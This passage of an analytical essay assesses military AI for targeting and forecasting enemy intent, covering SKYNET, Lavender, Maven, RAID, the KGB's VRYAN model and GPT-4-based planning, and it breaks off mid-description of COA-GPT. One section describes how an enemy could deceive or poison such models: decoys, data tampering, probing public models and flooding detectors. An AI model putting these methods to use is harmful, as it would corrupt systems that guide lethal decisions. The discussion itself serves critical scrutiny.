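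Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the methods "ridiculously optimistic". Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes the objection that testing a model on the records it learned from makes it look better than it is. The analysts held out each known pair, which partly addresses this objection. Holding out pairs does not address the complaint, also reported by SC Magazine, that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

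The analysts were encouraged by a trial on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This does not show whether the owners of the other 479 were couriers. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaida and an employee of Al Jazeera. Nextgov points out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A reporter who meets militants may well travel in much the same way as their couriers.

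These slides do not support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of people. They describe a search for couriers, who may be more useful to an intelligence agency alive because they lead to the people they serve. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that outsiders do not know what the agency did with its matches, and that the government did not appear to treat every match as a threat. It cites a count of 3,994 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000. A list on which one name in 25 is already of interest can be very useful for choosing whom to investigate next, but it would be indefensible as a reason to shoot someone.

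### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, scores of this kind reportedly did lead to strikes. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender software rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then let staff adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

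If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, as reported, the list included 3,700 people by mistake. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the software could have made that many mistakes by wrongly flagging only about one non-member in 600. The rate would be higher among adult men, who were the likely targets. The 10 percent is the share of the list that was wrong, which the NSA's 0.18 percent is not, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

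The size of the sample is a minor worry compared with what the officers counted as correct. If they checked 300 names, for example, the true error rate at that moment probably lay between 7 and 13 percent. But *+972 Magazine* describes the 90 percent in one place as affiliated with Hamas and in another as members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so these are quite different groups. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. He objected because this made the software more likely to select civilians.

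A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., also said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the software began to list civil defence personnel and police officers. The list had 37,000 names at its peak, but the sample was taken at one point early in the war. If the threshold was lower at the peak than when the sample was taken, the error rate of the longest list was probably above 10 percent.

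Even a correct rating could lead to the wrong man, because the army followed people through their phones. In wartime, people lose their phones, lend them or give them to relatives. Before a strike on a supposed junior militant, B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the voice on the phone was male. This check could reveal that a man's wife had his phone, but not that his son had it. The army usually struck at night, at home, so every mistake put a household at risk, and perhaps the neighbours. Two sources said that the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

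B. nevertheless defended the software because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger do affect judgement, but nobody has published an error rate for grieving soldiers assessing the same names.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition.

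Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said earlier. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The group believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the presentation does not show how analysts used the scores after October 2023, and the reported 20-second checks depend on unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

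Distribution shift may have made the ratings less accurate. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 suggests raising a person's rating if they frequently change phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. After that, a new address no longer distinguished militants from civilians who had obeyed the order. It is unknown whether Lavender used address changes in its ratings during the war.

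The Gospel produces lists of buildings. By December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said that it had used the Gospel to select many of them and that the software helped reduce civilian casualties, while critics called it unproven. Testing the claim about casualties would require comparable strikes that people planned without the Gospel.

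It is not obvious what counts as a mistake, because the lists contain different kinds of target. Human Rights Watch reports that they included tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. A cellar marked as a tunnel is an ordinary false positive. A power target may be correctly identified, in which case the objection is to the policy of attacking it. A family home is listed only because of who is supposed to live there, so an error about a person can put the wrong building on the list.

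An armed force can also wrongly mark a place as empty. To monitor the evacuation, the Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used mobile phones to estimate how many people remained in each. Human Rights Watch warns that phone masts give only a rough location, and that power cuts and network damage made it even less precise. A family whose phone batteries had run out would not be counted. The group also found what appears to be data from this system online, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Outdated records also mattered in the strike on the school in Minab.

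### What Maven recognises

Maven's image recognition does a simpler task than Lavender because it looks for objects. The first version went to the Middle East in December 2017 to search video from ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites the news site Defense One.

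In later tests with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, so the comparison is presumably no older than that. The training pictures came largely from deserts, and the software did worse in other surroundings. The earlier figure of 80 percent is not directly comparable, because the tests used different material and perhaps different definitions of success. The claims from the war with Iran are about speed, so they do not update either accuracy figure.

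Neither figure measures what share of the targets on a list are wrong. If "60 percent" means that the software found 60 of every 100 vehicles, it missed 40, but it may also have marked other objects as vehicles, and the figure would be the same whether it did so five times or 500.

Software that finds a smaller share of vehicles than an analyst does in the same pictures may still find far more overall. Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles are spread evenly across a month of video and the analysts have time to watch a tenth of it. If they spot 84 percent of the vehicles in the video they watch, they find 84. Software that watches everything and spots 60 percent finds 600. Supporters of machine advice are right that leaving video unwatched means missing vehicles, but whether the software is worth using depends on how many false detections come with the 600 and who has time to check them.

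A correct detection can also be dangerous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three men who had finished a day's work at an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book.

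The software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of object recognition would have scored the detection as a success. On this account, the fatal mistake was the step from "vehicle" to "enemy". But without the box, perhaps nobody would have looked at the men.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars has compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results from the version of Shabibi's investigation in *The Intercept*. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes before and 153 after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

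Most of the increase in deaths goes with the number of strikes. Had the deaths per strike stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from roughly 9 out of 64 to somewhat more than 30 out of 153, but this could also be chance. Differences of that size turn up about once in every four or five comparisons even when the underlying risk has not changed.

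The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump signed a directive that made parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". For most of the Obama years, American forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they were a threat to the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. This change would probably have led to more strikes and weaker checks even without new software.

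The two causes are hard to separate because nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. A better comparison would be between those nine months, before Maven arrived, and the two years that followed. Even then, nine months might include too few strikes, and nobody outside the military knows which later strikes used Maven. *The Intercept* itself names other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in a large enough sample.

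The counts are uncertain as well. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the whole campaign at 91 to 167 in the better-supported cases, while the American military has confirmed five. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes, while the military's press releases routinely reported none. The military's total therefore looks much too low. But a count of alleged strikes can also be too high. An analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, attributed an apparent doubling of American strikes in 2023 largely to strikes by other forces that Airwars had recorded as American.

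A civilian death does not necessarily mean that someone was wrongly labeled an enemy. A bomb can kill a bystander next to a correctly identified fighter, and looser rules may permit this. The Somali figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, and they are too weak to show that it made them more dangerous.

### Mistakes people make by eye

One strike in the later period shows that the date of a mistake reveals little about its cause. On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam accepted a lift in a maroon pickup near the Somali town of El Buur. An American task force watched the pickup on live video and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the watchers mistook the mother and child for one man, and that the strike killed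 them both. The Pentagon's investigators found that some of the Americans were inexperienced and that they never knew how many people they had killed, but also that the task force had followed standard procedures.

Maven had been in Somalia for four months by then, but by the investigators' account, people watching a screen made the mistake. A simple before-and-after count still attributes these deaths to Maven.

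In the best-known recent case, an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Observers had followed an aid worker's car on video for hours and mistaken his ordinary errands for preparations for a bomb attack. The Pentagon later admitted the mistake. The observers made this error even though they spent far longer watching this one car than the 20 seconds reportedly spent on each name in Gaza.

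Such cases do not give an error rate for human staffs, because nobody knows how many identifications were correct. They are also a biased sample, because the strikes that become famous are the ones where journalists reached the families.

### What a fair comparison would need

In his March 2026 commentary *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, Gary Marcus writes that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military carries out empirical studies of collateral damage. Such studies would be demanding but feasible, because the military already records most of what it does.

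The simplest test could be run without a war. Organisers would give the same archived video and intelligence files, and the same amount of time, to analysts with the software and to equally experienced analysts without it. They would need cases whose true answers they know, with a realistic share of ordinary lorries and men. Some cases should come from places and seasons that the software's training data do not cover. The test would measure how accurately analysts identify enemies, but not what people do under fire.

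For real operations, an armed force would have to record every nomination, including those it rejected. Each record would show who or what first proposed the target, the score, the threshold on that day, the software version and the evidence the reviewer opened. Without the rejected nominations, nobody can tell a system that makes few mistakes from one whose mistakes reviewers catch. Investigators would take a random sample of strikes and establish who was hit, without knowing whether software had been involved. They would need witnesses on the ground, given the gap between five confirmed deaths and Airwars' figure of 91 or more. They would also need to sample people and sites that the software had left unmarked, since only these give information about missed enemies.

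To separate the effects of the software from those of policy, commands could introduce a new system one unit at a time, in random order, while keeping the same strike rules for every unit. They should report wrong identifications, bystander deaths and the total number of strikes separately.

The study would also need about 430 strikes in each group to reliably detect a fall in wrong strikes from 10 percent to 5 percent. The Somali campaign was far too small. The war with Iran, with more than 1,000 targets in its first day, was large enough, but it could support such a study only if some comparable strikes went ahead without Maven and somebody kept the records.

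## Whether a model can predict what an enemy intends

Outsiders can seldom observe a government's plans directly, so software that predicts intent has to infer them from evidence such as troop movements, radio traffic and speeches. This works better the more the enemy's behavior differs from one plan to another.

### What a mobilisation reveals

Suppose a neighbouring army calls up its reservists. It has done this before 90 percent of its attacks, but also for 30 percent of its exercises. Before the call-up, analysts saw a 5 percent chance that the army was preparing an attack and a 95 percent chance that it was preparing an exercise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the updated chance. In 1,000 situations like this one:

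1. The army is preparing an attack in 50 and mobilises in 45 of them (90 percent).
2. It is preparing an exercise in 950 and mobilises in 285 of them (30 percent).
3. It therefore mobilises 330 times, and 45 of these, or about 14 percent, are attacks.

The call-up nearly triples the probability of an attack, but an exercise is still about six times as likely. Exercises are so common that even if only a modest share of them involve a call-up, those still outnumber the attacks, just as civilians can outnumber fighters on a list of suspects.

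The odds of an attack after a call-up equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a call-up is before an attack than before an exercise. Here that gives 1/19 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/19, or a chance of about 14 percent. If the army starts calling up reservists for 90 percent of its exercises as well, the ratio falls to 1 and the chance of an attack stays at 5 percent after a call-up. Analysts can then no longer use the call-up to infer the army's plans, even if the army hides nothing and they can count every reservist.

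More signs help only if they are independent. Three independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would raise the chance of an attack to 59 percent. But if the reservists, the fuel convoys and the extra radio traffic all follow automatically from a single mobilisation order, the second and third signs add nothing to the first, and the chance is still 14 percent. Software that multiplies all three ratios would wrongly report 59 percent.

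Some evidence of intent is much stronger than a mobilisation. In 1942 American codebreakers believed that the letters AF in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) recounts how the Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. It is hard to think of another reason for that message, so the likelihood ratio was very large. The codebreakers could predict the attack because the Japanese had given them a sign without knowing it, and they got that sign by designing a test rather than by searching past wars for a pattern.

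### Where the percentages come from

For real armies, figures like 90 and 30 percent come from few cases. If analysts know of ten past attacks and the army mobilised before nine of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 percent. If it mobilised for three of ten exercises, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Combining the low end of each range with the high end of the other, the chance of an attack after a mobilisation could be anywhere from 4 to 44 percent.

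The starting figure is often a matter of judgement. Analysts who began at 1 percent would end at 3 percent, and those who began at 20 percent would end at 43 percent, even if they agreed completely about what a mobilisation means. A program that prints only the final percentage hides this disagreement.

Other countries' wars supply more cases, but using them assumes that those countries made decisions in the same way as the current enemy. Müller and colleagues point out that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, and that advice on whether to start a war is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a government strikes first because software classified the other side's troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody will learn whether the other side would have attacked.

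The percentages also change as the enemy adapts. An army that knows its call-ups attract attention can call up reservists for more of its exercises, or prepare an attack with regular troops alone. Retraining the model on recent behaviour does little to correct the 90 percent figure, because there may have been no recent attack to learn from.

Another difficulty is that people tend to assume that an opponent reasons as they do, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) warned American analysts about this in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review that is now partly declassified. The analysts knew that the United States was not going to start a third world war, and they were liable to assume that Soviet leaders knew it too.

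Software doesn't remove this risk, because somebody has to tell it what the enemy wants or choose the material it learns from. A program that looks for the enemy's best move will mislead its users if the enemy commander is frightened, badly informed or following doctrine. Writing about their own field in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) note that culture, training and psychology can make the enemy's most likely action very different from the one that would serve it best.

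### RAID against a human staff

The best evidence that software can predict an enemy comes from the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2004 to 2008. Its researchers tested whether a program could anticipate the moves of irregular fighters in a city as well as an experienced staff could. They used live opponents, which few projects of this kind have done.

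RAID combined several methods. One part used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to infer each enemy team's likely emotions and goals from what it did. A team that kept hanging back, for example, might be demoralised and so less likely to attack. Another part treated the battle as a game in which each side pursues its own objectives and responds to the other. No computer could search every possible sequence of moves (the researchers put the complexity of their scenarios at 10 to the power of 10,700), so the program used a few general rules to search only the promising ones. Because each side's best move depends on the other's, the program forecast the enemy's moves and recommended its own side's moves together. A separate module looked for deception.

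*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first two experiments. Kott worked at DARPA and Ownby was one of its contractors, so this is the programme's own account. In each wargame, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 teams of insurgents in a simulated city. He might have to defend four buildings, rescue an aircrew or withdraw. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could move them as they liked.

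The commander played every scenario twice, once with four human assistants and once with RAID instead. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. The insurgent players were not told which kind of opponent they faced, and said in interviews afterwards that they had been unable to tell. The organisers discarded a few pairs of games in which something had spoiled the comparison. This is a careful design, and better than a demonstration in which the developer chooses the examples.

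RAID was clearly better than the human assistants at forecasting movement. Their forecasts of where enemy teams would be were, on average, about twice as far off as the program's, and in some games RAID placed 19 of the 20 teams to within one building. Its advantage in winning battles was much less certain. In the second experiment, commanders using RAID averaged 75.5 points and those with human assistants 72.3, over nine pairs of games with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance as 81 percent, short of the usual standard of 95. Across both experiments, RAID won 11 of 18 pairs, and a program exactly as good as the staff would win at least that many about a quarter of the time.

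Matching four experienced people would still be useful, because most commanders at this level have no such staff. However, these first experiments made prediction easier than it would be in war. Both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit at all times. The forecasts reached only 30 minutes ahead. The scenario also settled the largest question about intent, because everybody knew that the insurgents meant to fight and roughly what they were fighting over.

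The results on emotion also need to be read with care. RAID identified demoralised or unenthusiastic teams 10 to 15 minutes before the human assistants did. In one game it marked a team on the commander's flank as cowardly. He left the flank exposed and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had assigned emotions to some of the insurgent teams and told the players to act them out, so RAID could recognise a wargamer acting cowardly at a desk, which may not look much like how a frightened man behaves in a street.

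### When most of the enemy is hidden

*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes later experimental games without the perfect view. The commander began with information on only about 20 to 25 percent of the enemy force and learned the rest from what his troops and sensors saw. RAID and the human assistants had to estimate where the hidden fighters were.

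To measure the error, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged all the circles together until they contained half of the enemy's real positions. The final radius was the score, so lower was better. Sixty percent of RAID's estimates scored 76 metres or less, while 60 percent of the human assistants' estimates scored 115 metres or less. RAID scored 50 metres or less on 34 percent of its estimates and the assistants on 10 percent, a difference in accuracy that in a city can mean placing the enemy on the wrong street.

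This measure ignores the half of the enemy that is hardest to find. A program could place ten teams perfectly, miss the other ten completely and still get an excellent score, even if some of the teams it missed were waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks acknowledge this and say that a measure covering 60 percent of the enemy could lead to quite different conclusions. The way they recorded estimates may also have favoured the software. RAID's log gave a position for every minute, whereas the human assistants entered new estimates about every 15 minutes, so some of theirs may have been out of date when the researchers compared them with the enemy's actual positions.

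These figures also concern where the enemy was, not what it planned to do next. Knowing where fighters are hiding is valuable and helps predict their moves, but predicting those moves is a separate task.

Kott and Milks explain why they compared RAID with people instead of setting a fixed standard of accuracy. They found very few real battles for which anyone knew the enemy's true situation in enough detail. In wargames, too, the size of the error depends heavily on how well the enemy hides. They therefore proposed this test:

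P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

S is the true situation, S′ is the software's estimate and S″ is a human staff's estimate. The software passes if its error is smaller than the staff's with a probability above a chosen minimum, θ. Both face the same opponent, so a clever enemy makes the task harder for each and the comparison stays fair.

That holds only if deception affects people and software about equally. A real enemy who knew about RAID would look for tricks that work specifically on the program. The insurgent players couldn't do this because they didn't know when they were facing it. Keeping them ignorant made the comparison fairer but removed an advantage that an enemy might have in war. A relative test also can't show that either estimate is good enough to act on, since the better of the two may still be poor.

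The Army later tried RAID with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, where a company commander used it from his vehicle. Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for that trial. According to Wikipedia's draft article *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, which a reviewer had criticised for weak sourcing, American military agencies had funded 18 projects using a descendant of the software by 2021. If that is right, the software was much in demand, but the number of projects doesn't measure its accuracy.

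### Plans that only seemed to look ahead

A slightly older program, CADET, shows how easily an expert can mistake stored rules for foresight. Kott and Ownby describe how it turned a commander's rough sketch of an operation into a detailed plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds. It used stored rules to account for the enemy. For example, when one friendly unit had to pass through another's lines, the program checked for enemy artillery within range, then added an enemy bombardment and a response to the plan.

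In a blind test, nine officers graded plans by CADET and by human staffs on a scale where 5 meant typical quality for the time. CADET averaged 4.2 and the humans 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each plan took a human staff about 16 person-hours and a person using CADET about 0.4. The judges never felt that CADET had neglected the enemy, and its plans seemed to anticipate enemy actions several moves ahead.

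The program worked backwards from the key events in the commander's sketch and filled in the details. It did not look ahead, and Kott and Ownby call its apparent foresight "largely an illusion". It could not reason about deception, fear or the enemy's mistakes. The judges had assessed whether the plans looked right, which is a useful test of a planning tool. But approval by experienced officers is poor evidence that a program can predict anything, unless somebody also compares its forecasts with what an enemy did.

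DARPA's Deep Green project took a more cautious approach to prediction. A commander could sketch a plan on a screen and explore its possible results. A component called Blitzkrieg would simulate the many ways the plan might turn out, and another, Crystal Ball, would estimate how likely and how useful each of these futures was, updating its estimates as reports arrived from the field. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, because nobody has to pick a single future at the start. It still fails if the simulation never produces the enemy's actual plan, or if the estimated probabilities are wrong. The project has ended, and public information about it mostly covers its design, not how its forecasts compared with events.

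### A Soviet index of danger

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. The Advisory Board's review calls it VRYAN, after the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Many of the details come from intelligence sources whose identities the government still keeps secret, and the Board qualifies much of its description with "reportedly".

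The model held tens of thousands of weighted items on military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees updated it, and the state planning committee sent secret data on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. Such factors might matter a great deal in a long industrial war, but it is much less obvious what analysts could learn from currency reserves about a missile attack that would be over in an hour.

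VRYAN scored Soviet power on a scale that fixed the United States at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred a score of 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly redacted passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the redaction hides who made this claim.

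VRYAN's score of 45 measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, not the danger of an attack. Its analysts had assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior, so the score could become more alarming without any new evidence that Americans wanted a war. In terms of Bayes' rule, the KGB had decided in advance that Soviet weakness was evidence of a coming attack, then carefully measured the weakness. The assumption also fitted Soviet doctrine, which held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would gain an overwhelming advantage. The analysts may well have been mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an enemy thinks as you do, and built that assumption into the model.

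The Board suspects the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports from the model. Early in 1981, the year the war scare began, the KGB also used a computer program to help prepare an estimate, according to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the period.

Alongside the calculations, Soviet and allied spies collected signs of an attack in a programme known as RYaN. Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents, reports that the KGB received money for 300 new posts to monitor and report on a Western first strike that the West had never contemplated. Notes by the Stasi, East Germany's security service, suggest that people in both services worried about a lack of clear-headedness in the effort. A service that pays hundreds of people to find signs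 of an attack will probably receive many, since they can always count a lit office window or a cancelled holiday as one. If leaders receive fewer of the reports that found nothing unusual, they will see warnings accumulate even when nothing has changed.

It is plausible that the expanding programme increased Soviet anxieties, according to an essay republished by Strategic Study India (2014). One reason to take this seriously is a CIA history's argument that Soviet leaders wanted RYaN's data less to retaliate than to get a warning that would let them strike first.

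Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. The best-known moment is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Board found that Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert and concluded that the fear was real. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues instead that Soviet and allied observers took the exercise calmly and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. These accounts partly concern different things, because a model could have been producing scores before the worldwide search for signs worked properly. Even the Board could not establish how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence that military plans depended on the score. The episode therefore shows that an intelligence service can build its own fear into a model and then receive scores that reflect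 it, but not that a computer almost started a nuclear war.

American analysts made the opposite mistake. Two estimates in 1984 stated with great confidence that Soviet leaders did not believe war was near, and treated their statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board wanted analysts to set out several explanations instead, and to weigh each by both its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda was the more likely explanation in 1984, ignoring a real fear could have been far more dangerous than taking a feigned one seriously.

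The same reasoning applies to the 14 percent chance of an attack in the example of the neighbouring army. That chance might justify bringing troops back from leave, if being caught unprepared would be many times worse than the expense, but it would not justify striking first, since in 86 cases out of 100 the strike would start a war with an army that was only exercising. The neighbour may also notice the cancelled leave and interpret it as a mobilisation. When Soviet forces raised their alert in 1983, the American officers in charge of Able Archer did nothing in response. The Board thought they were right, but noted that they had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean.

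### Language models in the role of a foreign leader

VRYAN needed a large staff and an expensive computer, whereas anyone can now ask a language model to answer as a particular president would. The answer can be convincing, because a model trained on a leader's speeches can imitate his vocabulary, grievances and favourite historical comparisons. But leaders make speeches to persuade, reassure or frighten people, and outsiders wrote much of the other material about them. An imitation based on these texts may reproduce the leader's public character but fail to predict what he would do in private.

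The best test of such a simulation would compare its forecasts with the leader's real decisions. Asking people who know him whether it sounds like him is a weaker test, as CADET's judges show. Past crises are poor test cases because the model was probably trained on accounts of how they ended, so it may get the Cuban missile crisis right from memory. Testers would have to record its forecasts before the decisions are made and keep the same version of the model throughout. They would also need to compare it with a simple program. In the example of the neighbouring army, a program that always answers "no attack" is right 95 percent of the time but never gives a warning.

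Human experts on foreign leaders face much the same problem. People develop reliable intuition through practice and feedback, but these analysts get little prompt feedback. A language model might therefore predict a leader's intentions as well as they do, although colleagues can at least question an analyst about her sources.

A simulated leader may be more useful for suggesting possibilities than for choosing between them. Analysts could ask it for the strongest case that the other side is frightened and the strongest case that the other side is bluffing, then look for evidence that would distinguish the two. This would help analysts avoid settling on a single explanation, which the Board complained they had done. This use becomes risky when a commander receives the answers as a forecast, because the most fluent explanation may not be the most probable.

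### Feeding a model false evidence

The discussion so far assumes that the evidence is genuine, but an enemy has good reason to fake some of it. Decoys are the simplest method. A dummy launcher can be mapped as a real one, and enough of them in one place can make a quiet sector look like the site of the next attack. Software that infers plans from positions may then attribute plans to a brigade that doesn't exist, even if its method of inference is sound.

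An enemy can distort the inference itself by sending false signals. It can make an exercise look like an attack, as in the example of the reservists, or an attack look like an exercise. If it mobilises every spring and goes home every summer, software that keeps learning from recent events will come to classify mobilisation as harmless. The enemy has then corrupted the training data through its own behaviour, without tampering with a computer. Kott and Ownby warned that any system for recognising an enemy's patterns could become a means of deceiving the side that uses it.

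An enemy with access to the records can tamper with them directly, by adding false examples, removing true ones or changing labels. Small samples make this easier. If a model's training data contain only ten attacks, changing two of them alters a fifth of the examples, whereas two false pictures among thousands of pictures of lorries would probably make little difference.

An enemy may also study the model. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) points out that anyone can download a public model and look for inputs it gets wrong. Engineers who adapt such a model for military use usually change only a small part of it, so many of its weaknesses are likely to survive. The technology has changed greatly since 2019, but the concern is still relevant now that the Pentagon uses freely downloadable models alongside commercial ones. The paper also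 describes how an attacker in network security can flood a detector with false alarms while making the real threat harder to see. It recommends using several different models for the same task, because a trick that fools one may not fool the others. This is good advice, but different models offer little protection if they all read the same false reports.

Software can look for deception too. Kott and Ownby suggest asking which interpretation would help the enemy most if its opponent believed it, and checking for events that earlier forecasts can't explain. The staff can also give more weight to signs that are hard to fake. A radio operator can easily imitate a headquarters, but moving a month's ammunition to the border takes lorries, fuel and men away from other work. But an analyst who treats every sign as a possible trick will also dismiss the real ones.

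In RAID's first experiments, the insurgent players attempted nine feints. The human assistants identified three and the software identified four, a difference far too small to show which was better. Both missed most of the feints, even though they could see every enemy team on the map.

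## Whether the recommended responses are sound

A commander who knew exactly what the enemy intended would still have to decide how to respond. Software that recommends a response works in four steps, and an error in any of them can lead to bad advice.

1. Somebody states the aim in a form that a program can use. "Stop the attacks on shipping" may become "destroy as many launchers as possible", which rules out any way of stopping the attacks that leaves the launchers standing.
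2. The program takes in a picture of the situation. A wrongly identified building or a mistaken forecast of the enemy's intentions enters here, and the later steps treat it as fact.
3. A model proposes options by combining the moves its designers allowed. If they included no move for waiting, no plan will involve waiting.
4. A score or a simulation ranks the options according to whatever it counts.

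Suppose a commander wants to get supplies to a besieged garrison before it runs out of ammunition at dawn. Her software awards 10 points for each enemy vehicle destroyed and deducts 10 for each friendly vehicle lost.

| Plan | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Friendly vehicles lost | Score | Chance that supplies arrive by dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush the enemy's tank column | 12 | 2 | 100 | 10% |
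| Seize the mountain pass | 3 | 1 | 20 | 70% |
| Send lorries along a forest track | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The software ranks the plans in exactly the wrong order. Adding points for supplying the garrison, multiplied by the chance of success, could correct this, but the ranking would then depend on how many points the programmer chose. With 100 points, the ambush still comes first. With 150, the pass comes first, with 125 points to the track's 120, and above 200 the track comes first. A programmer who settles on 150 has decided that supplying the garrison is worth 15 enemy vehicles, probably without asking the commander. It would be safer to reject every plan with less than, say, a 60 percent chance of getting supplies through, and compare the rest on losses.

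The body count in Vietnam had the same fault. The ambush's 100 points are an accurate count, but of the wrong thing.

Searching through many plans can also inflate the winning score, even if nobody exaggerates results to please superiors, as units in Vietnam did. Suppose every plan is really worth 50 points and the simulation's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The top score will average about 58 among three plans and about 79 among 300, although all the plans are equally good. The staff can correct this by running the winner through a fresh simulation, unless both simulations contain the same mistake.

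### COA-GPT in a computer game

COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory program whose scoring Gallitelli criticised, goes through all four steps. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe giving a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a mission, a terrain description, every unit's position and short extracts from Army doctrine. The model had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. It wrote a plan within seconds, and a person could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

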